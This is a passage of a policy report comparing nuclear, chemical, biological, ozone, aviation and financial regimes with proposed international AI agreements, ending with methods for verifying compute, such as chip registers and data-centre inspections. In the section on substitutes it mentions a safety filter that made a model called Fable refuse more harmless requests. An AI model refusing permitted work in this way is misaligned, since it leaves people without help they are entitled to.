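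More than 140 states have brought the voluntary protocol into force, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the wider access it provides still depends on each state's consent. Iran, for example, stopped applying the protocol in 2021, when its enrichment programme was causing the most concern.

### North Korea and the limits of enforcement

In North Korea, inspectors noticed the problem early. The country didn't let them in fully until 1992, seven years after joining the treaty. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

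The IAEA could only report the matter to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In 1994, the United States negotiated a deal that froze the country's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

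Detection had given other governments almost ten years to act, and the deal probably delayed North Korea's bomb. But China and the United States disagreed about how hard to press North Korea, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. The Security Council has imposed sanctions since 2006 without persuading it to disarm. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

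Military force can also undermine inspection. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

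The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

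A programme of this size might have been hard to hide from inspectors with wide access. But they would have needed more than a list of stocks, because a laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a tiny sample within days and destroy it just as quickly. The same equipment can make vaccines.

#### The failed protocol of 2001

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

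The concern about secrets was reasonable. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and a competitor could obtain that strain from an inspector's sample. Supporters of the protocol replied that companies could cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors took away. These limits would have protected some secrets but also made violations easier to hide. The talks ended without an agreement, and the convention still has no inspection system.

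AI developers have even more to lose, because a thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the finished product, which may have cost billions of dollars. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore look for ways to check large-scale computing without revealing models, data or code. Their six methods include programmes for whistleblowers, who might expose a secret project as Pasechnik did.

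### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can work in a large private industry. It took effect in 1997 and requires every member to declare and destroy its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction and inspects civilian factories. The convention sorts chemicals into three groups by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A factory's duties depend on which chemicals it makes and in what quantity.

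Chemical companies helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let companies protect confidential information. They also had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with states that do not join.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed that all of it was destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Most of the delay came from the cost of destroying the weapons safely and from local opposition to burning them.

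The system is less effective at finding hidden stocks. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

#### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed during the civil war, finishing by June 2014.

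But the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigation. OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. After the government fell in December 2024, its successor invited inspectors back, and they had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

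Investigators also blamed Syrian forces for attacks with chlorine. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but inspectors cannot track all chlorine because cities use it to treat drinking water. AI models present the same difficulty when one model can both repair a bank's software and attack it.

Even so, the operation removed most of Syria's declared arsenal at a time when rebel groups might have captured it. The Soviet biological programme grew for years under a treaty that had no inspectors. Chemical stockpiles are easier to find than germs, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that inspection helps even when a government lies to the inspectors.

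### An "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, to oversee any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026 and added that the body must be able to respond rapidly to change (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In July he called for a US-led forum and named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and financial standards as models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026) responded by calling for a global agency, arguing that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

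In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed levels of capability. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Australia, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

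RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, doubts that anyone could govern something as complex as AI in Russia, China and the United States at once. The Russian state agency's headline presents him as an opponent of global control, but he also supports some common criteria. He wants to work with leading AI companies to obtain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom.

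#### The case for counting chips

An AI agency would need something to count, as nuclear inspectors count plutonium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies compute as among the most promising things to check and explains that even developers find many properties of their models difficult to verify. Dangerous abilities would therefore be hard to count.

Chips have several of the qualities that make nuclear accounting possible: they are physical objects that nobody can copy over the internet, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 companies make each type of nuclear equipment on an international export-control list. Many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies. Unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, chips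 go out of date within a few years, so a state that lost access to new ones would gradually fall behind.

Belfield proposes an agency that would monitor training runs above a compute threshold, which several governments had set at around 10²⁶ operations. States without an approved regulatory system could not import advanced chips. As in the nuclear bargain, states would accept inspection in return for access to technology.

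The inspectors would also face the problem that Iraq exposed. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into checking that declared computing is what the operator claims and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres. Smugglers have already brought so many chips into China that an agency would probably start with very incomplete records of where chips are. Chips don't emit radiation, and inspectors can't swab a site to find out whether chips have been there. But a large data centre uses a lot of electricity, which makes it harder to hide than the chips themselves.

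#### The case that software breaks the analogy

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed relatively little over the decades, but the amount of compute needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve. If it fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

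One response is to set the threshold much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those above 10²². It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored facilities. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China to build about 41,000 clusters of that size.

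Scher and colleagues also propose restricting some AI research, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving. Inspectors cannot count ideas, so they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This part of the plan resembles biological arms control more than nuclear accounting. Scientists in many countries would also be asked to give up work that might be useful for medicine or industry.

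The other difficulty is that models can be copied. As Hatz observes, the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike plutonium, a model can be stolen without leaving its owner with less of it. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier and become widely available. An agency that counted chips could help control the training of new frontier models, but it could do little about copies of existing ones.

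Belfield accepts part of this objection, agreeing that the finished model is intangible but noting that the equipment used to train it is physical. Belfield also says that the case for the agency would be much weaker if progress no longer depended on ever-larger training runs, or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

#### Access, inspectors and penalties

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it, and Belfield would give an AI agency the same two jobs. This might attract the governments that put capacity-building first at the UN. But promoting a technology can also help states build weapons. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, the same model weights may be both useful and dangerous. An agency would do better to share computing power, training and supervised access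 to models than to share the weights of the most capable models.

The staff would need to be experts whom rival governments trusted. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that countries without frontier developers could provide them, because they have no companies to favour and less reason to steal secrets. Australia did something similar for nuclear testing. In 1996, when a single state could block the test-ban treaty, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, and it now hosts 21 monitoring facilities. But such help from middle powers cannot replace the great powers' consent. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

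That consent would matter more for AI than for the NPT. IAEA inspectors mainly check states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there.

A closer precedent may be the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other for 13 years. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, but it shows that rivals can accept close inspection if it applies to both sides.

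If an AI agency reported violations to the Security Council, any permanent member could veto a response, including the United States and China, the two countries the agency would most need to inspect. The agency would also have to act much faster than the IAEA, whose dispute with North Korea lasted ten years before the country finally left the NPT, because a new AI model may be out of date within a year.

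An agency could still start small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield notes, and member states expanded them over decades. An AI agency could begin by comparing test results and recording large data centres that states chose to declare. It would then have procedures and trained staff if an accident made governments willing to give it more power.

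### The inequality objection

The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". Members without the weapons also have little control over enforcement, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes as a form of structural domination.

States without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because of cuts by the United States and Russia. But the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal.

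The treaty's review conference failed in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Each time, members deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). Inequality was therefore not the immediate cause. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists disarmament and access to peaceful technology among the lasting divisions.

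An unequal offer can also prevent an agreement from starting. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could object to a cap on compute for the same reason.

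Defenders of the NPT reply that a country without nuclear weapons is still safer if its neighbours have none. A country that cannot build frontier models would likewise benefit from rules that made an engineered pathogen less likely. This is a good reason to limit dangerous abilities, but not to let a few governments decide who may have ordinary AI. Most countries can manage without nuclear power, but they would find it much harder to do without a technology that could be used in every hospital, school and business.

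The Chemical Weapons Convention is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it has the same rules for every member. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stockpiles and had to destroy all of them. They could accept this partly because chemical weapons added little to their power. Neither the United States nor China would say the same of frontier AI.

An equal rule for AI is easier to imagine if it concerns safety instead of possession. Every developer whose models exceed a certain capability could face the same tests, wherever it was based. At first the burden would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, but a middle power that later built a frontier model would have to meet the same standard. A permanent cap on training would be less equal, even if it applied to everyone, because the leading developers could keep the models they already had while nobody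 else could match them.

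## What ozone, aviation and financial rules show

Governments wanted refrigeration, air travel and banking to grow, and still accepted common rules for them. A country that ignored the rules stood to lose customers, suppliers or investment. These rules are a closer comparison for AI than weapons treaties, under which governments mostly give up things that their economies can do without.

### The Montreal Protocol

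Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so no country could protect itself alone. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Every country has since ratified it.

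#### Staged limits and regular revision

The first version did not ban CFCs. It cut their use in steps, which gave companies time to adapt, and the parties soon made the steps steeper. Developed countries accepted these limits on the main CFCs:

| Agreed in | Limits compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
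| 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

These revisions were quick because of an unusual voting rule. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a substance the protocol already covers. The majority must include most of the developed countries and most of the developing ones. The new limit then binds every party without further ratification. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years, so the parties have a regular occasion to act.

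Adding a new substance is slower, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all parties to the amendment have met their first targets.

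#### Trade restrictions

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have benefited from a healthier ozone layer while its factories took over the CFC business. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the rules that prevented this. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993, exports to them as well. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those from non-members.

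Two details made the restrictions more effective. A non-member could be exempted if the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it, so the penalty depended on conduct. A state that had joined the protocol but rejected the controls on a particular substance also counted as a non-member for that substance, which gave members a reason to accept later amendments.

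The earlier ten-state example shows how a trade ban between members and non-members can change a government's decision. Each state was 5 better off without the safeguard. Suppose that trade in the affected goods with each other state is worth 1. If the other nine states are all members, a state that stays out gains 5 but loses trade worth 9, so it should join. If only four of the others are members, a state that joins gives up 5 and trades with those four instead of the five outsiders, so it should stay out. With these numbers, a state is better off joining only when at least eight of the other nine have joined.

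A trade ban works best once the countries that impose it control most of the market. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it had been ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled.

#### The fund and extra time

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used few CFCs per person ten more years to meet its limits. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. The fund can pay, for example, for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to stop using CFCs. China joined the protocol only after this, in 1991, and India in 1992, which suggests that the threat of trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty was not enough for them.

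The sums are small for a global programme. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first HFC plans of 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each. In November 2026 the parties agreed to add $695 million to the fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

#### Results

Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

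The ozone record has some flaws. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The government then acted against illegal producers there, and emissions fell. Companies are also allowed to use some CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more of these gases escape than experts had expected.

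#### How much did cheap substitutes matter?

One explanation for the success is that CFCs were easy to give up. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefit at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. The United States was therefore like the large state in the earlier example that would pay for the safeguard whatever the others did. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements.

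But many of the substitutes were not ready in 1987. Spray cans were easy to change, and the United States had banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. Refrigerators and car air conditioners needed chemicals that nobody was yet making on a commercial scale. DuPont had largely stopped its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely. Once the protocol gave chemical companies reason to expect a market, they resumed the research and began selling a replacement within a few years.

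So the rules helped create the cheap substitutes that made compliance easy. Governments were also lucky, because a deadline gives chemists a reason to look for a substitute but doesn't guarantee they will find one.

### Aviation safety

Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights in 2025. There were four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million departures, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. These figures show that an industry can grow very large under common rules. They don't measure the rules' effect on safety, because better aircraft and training explain some of the safety record.

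#### ICAO's standards and audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for matters such as pilot licences and the condition of aircraft. Governments apply these standards to their own airlines. ICAO audits the governments to check whether each has the laws, inspectors and technical knowledge to supervise its airlines.

By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 states, or 97% of its members. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* gives an average score of 68.67% for that period, and only 56.05% for accident investigation. After 25 years of audits, the average government still fell short on almost a third of what ICAO checked. ICAO publishes the scores, which can embarrass a government, but it cannot stop an airline from flying.

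#### American assessments and market access

The United States can restrict foreign airlines because, under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to fly there. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the American regulator uses this power. A small team of inspectors and a lawyer normally spends about a week with a foreign aviation authority and compares the authority's work with ICAO's standards in eight areas. If the authority fails in one or more, the FAA can put the country in Category 2. That country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

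When the FAA began assessing foreign aviation authorities in the 1990s, two-thirds of those it assessed were deficient, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). Their countries had all already accepted ICAO's standards, so a legal duty alone had not ensured compliance.

The FAA gave Mexico a Category 2 safety rating from May 2021 to September 2023, which barred American airlines from selling tickets under their own flight codes on Mexican planes. Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% to about 27%, according to Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Travel was also recovering from the pandemic, so the rating may not explain the whole loss. The FAA sent experts to help Mexico correct the problems.

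The FAA was judging the Mexican government, but Mexican airlines lost the business, so they had a strong reason to press the government to hire inspectors and change its laws. An AI rule could create the same pressure if developers lost customers because their home government supervised them badly.

A country could abuse this power, because its own airlines compete with those of the countries whose regulators it assesses. Courthouse News' *FAA restores Mexico's top air safety rating* reported that some people questioned the FAA's motives in the Mexican case and the time it took to restore the rating. ICAO's standards limit the potential for abuse, because the FAA has to explain which of them a country has failed to meet.

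### Banking and money-laundering rules

#### Basel capital standards

Central banks and regulators from large economies founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. It sets minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors are at risk. Under Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, a bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets should normally hold at least $7 billion of the safest kind of capital.

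The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until governments put them into national law. Governments have reason to do so, because lenders may charge more to banks that look weak and foreign regulators may refuse to let those banks open branches. But governments still worry about their competitors. Britain postponed the last part of Basel III to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

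#### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, which also lack treaty force. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they are working to fix them and on a "blacklist" if they are not. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks become wary of customers from a listed country because they fear trouble with their own regulators.

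In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated how grey-listing affects foreign investment and lending. They compared quarterly data from 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the grey list. An algorithm searched 2,842 possible control variables, such as credit ratings and American interest rates, for those that best predicted either capital inflows or a listing. The final comparison controlled for all the variables it selected.

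Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would therefore lose about $1.9 billion in inflows in a quarter. The estimate is uncertain because quarters near a listing made up only about 0.7% of the data. It also falls to 4.8% if the comparison covers only one quarter on either side of the listing instead of three. A corruption scandal missing from the data could have both frightened investors and led to the listing.

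In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller effect of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done in anticipation, which may explain the lower figure. When a country left the list, it recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss. Both studies suggest that a list with no legal penalty can be expensive for a country, but neither shows that money laundering fell.

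The costs are also uneven. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. None of the 19 countries on the grey list in February 2021 belonged to the G7, which had founded the FATF. Weaker regulation in poorer countries could explain this, but in 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies and did not grey-list it.

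### Statistical evidence on treaties

These cases are well known partly because the rules had visible effects, so they may give too favourable a picture of international agreements. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a broader review that they and their colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2022. The team collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Earth.Org describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of very few of them.

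The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency had no such association. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have less effect, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text to satisfy more governments.

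The environmental result is an average, so it does not contradict the success of the Montreal Protocol. The finding on transparency is more worrying for AI, since most current proposals rely on reports, shared test results and scientific panels. These may help governments recognise a danger, but the review gives little reason to expect that these measures alone will change behaviour.

#### Selection problems

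Governments choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effects hard to measure. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries have already stopped using a dangerous chemical, and only those 60 join a treaty against it. All the members comply and none of the outsiders do, but the treaty has changed nothing. Conversely, if the countries with the worst pollution join because they want help, members will look worse than outsiders even if the treaty works.

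Researchers can compare the same country before and after it joins an agreement, but governments often join when they are already changing their policy. And when nearly every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, few or no outsiders are left for comparison.

The finding about enforcement has the same weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Or they may insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make enforcement look less useful.

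Countries can punish violations of a trade agreement in kind, which they can't do with most other treaties. If one country breaks its promise and raises tariffs, another can raise its own. But a government cannot sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. Many AI safety rules are also hard to enforce in kind. If China allowed the release of a dangerous open-weight model, the United States would gain nothing by releasing another. A pause in development is different, because each side can respond to cheating by resuming its own work. For most other safety rules, the penalty would have to involve something else, such as trade.

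### What carries over to AI

#### No ready substitute

A family that replaced its CFC refrigerator got another one that kept food cold. But no other technology can do everything a frontier model does, so a permanent limit on AI capability would keep depriving people of some benefits.

Rules on safeguards are closer to the ozone case, because a well-protected model can replace a poorly protected one. The filter that Anthropic trained after the June 2026 suspension, for example, made Fable safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Governments could require stronger protection in stages, giving developers time to reduce these refusals. For open-weight models, a deadline would be a bet that researchers will find safeguards that users cannot remove. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol made a similar bet on refrigerants, but they had better reasons to expect success.

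An AI fund would also be harder to design. Officials can calculate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but most countries buy AI models and have nothing to convert. The money might do more good paying for testing laboratories and training for regulators, which would also meet some of the demand at the UN for capacity-building.

#### Fast change

A review every four years is adequate for gases that stay in the atmosphere for decades, but several generations of AI models can appear in four years. States could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule and put technical limits in an annex that a large majority can change without new ratifications. But the United States and China would be reluctant to let other countries outvote them on limits for their own companies.

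Aviation rules show how states could depend less on technical limits. The FAA assesses whether a foreign government can supervise its airlines, not whether each plane is safe. A country could likewise assess whether another government's AI regulator has legal powers, skilled staff and access to models before release. Its findings would stay valid for longer than test results for any one model. But aviation regulators have learned which checks matter from decades of crash investigations, and AI regulators have much less experience.

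#### Disputed harm

Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a disaster, and scientists can measure ozone. Governments still disagree about whether the worst risks from AI are real, and Kratsios has dismissed some of them as speculative.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole and before researchers had settled its cause. They began with modest limits and tightened them as the evidence improved. A first agreement on AI could also be modest, provided that it set a date for review and gave the parties a way to act on what they had learned. Cyberattacks would be a good subject to start with, because investigators can count victims and identify the tools used.

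#### Few suppliers

A few developers make most frontier models, just as a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. This concentration makes supervision easier, but it also reverses the balance of power that helped American aviation inspectors, who had leverage because foreign airlines need the American market. Most of the leading AI suppliers are American, and foreign hospitals and companies need their products, so a middle power that excluded a developer could hurt its own economy more than the developer's.

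Buyers still have some power. In March 2019, after a second fatal crash of the Boeing 737 Max, China, the EU and many other governments grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. But airlines had other planes to fly, while a country that rejected both American and Chinese AI models would have few good alternatives. A milder restriction, like the FAA's Category 2 rating, would let customers keep the models they already use and block only new ones.

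The FATF's public list works because banks fear their own regulators. A similar list for AI would have less force, because companies that buy AI usually face no penalty for choosing a supplier from a badly regulated country. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends the FATF and Basel rules as models for AI and argues that an AI standard needs comparable enforcement. But grey-listing has mainly hurt countries with little power, while the leading AI developers are in the two countries that others would find hardest to list.

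The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-member states that comply may be more useful to middle powers. They could extend it to companies, so that a developer that met their standard would keep its access even if its government rejected the framework. Some American developers might accept this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, although the US government did not.

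## How states could check compliance

Market restrictions and public lists influence a government only if others can find out whether it keeps the rules. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping them. It ends when inspectors report their findings, and deciding on a penalty is part of enforcement.

Verification between states has to work even when a government helps its own companies cheat. This makes it different from domestic supervision, in which a government or an independent body checks companies in its own country. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Their reports could reassure Americans, but officials in Beijing might suspect that the US government had a secret project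 elsewhere or had told the evaluators what to leave out.

### What inspectors would need to establish

Some rules are much harder to check than others:

| Rule | What inspectors need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Nobody has trained a model with more computation than the rule allows | Hidden data centres |
| Required safety test | The developer tested the same model that it deployed | Tests may miss dangerous abilities |
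| Ban on a use | Nobody runs a model for the banned purpose | A few chips may be enough |
| Secure storage | The model's weights have not left protected systems | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm four claims: that the work a developer declares took place as described, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work, and that there are no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

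Verification is only about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, so its risk of discovery would be 20%.

### The six-layer scheme

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, propose six ways of checking these claims, which they call layers:

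1. security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips do
2. network taps, which record the data that passes between chips
3. sensors outside the chips, which measure signals such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Each layer could in principle check all four claims by itself, so if one failed, the others could still catch a violation. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller projects could be impossible to distinguish from measurement error, and checking them would mean intruding on many more people.

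The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. The technical layers are less mature. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems, and they don't say when that might happen.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long each method would take to prepare. They assume that the great powers strongly want an agreement and that a state might spend billions of dollars trying to cheat.

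| Method | Feasibility | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips during inspections | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognising approved work from power use and similar signals | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running part of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
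| Tamper-proof processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These are rough estimates of working time, so the wait will be longer if nobody funds the work. Baker and colleagues found that donors granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on tamper-proof monitoring devices, a tiny sum compared with spending on data centres.

### Tracking chips

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors would record each chip's identity there, then visit random samples of chips to check that they were where their owners said. This would show who held the chips but not how the chips were used. It would also expose the location and size of data centres, which is less sensitive than the models inside. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their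 nuclear weapons bases were.

Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had located only about 15% of the total in specific buildings. It had looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more, though Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

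Future chips could help by reporting their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The method reveals only a rough location, which protects some secrets. But each chip needs a secret digital key to prove its identity, and current chips may not protect their keys well enough against a powerful state.

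### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors visiting a site can use existing technology to count its chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to detect whether anyone moves them. They would also see the site's layout and equipment, and perhaps some weaknesses in its security. But they cannot tell from a count whether the chips are training a banned model or answering questions from hospitals.

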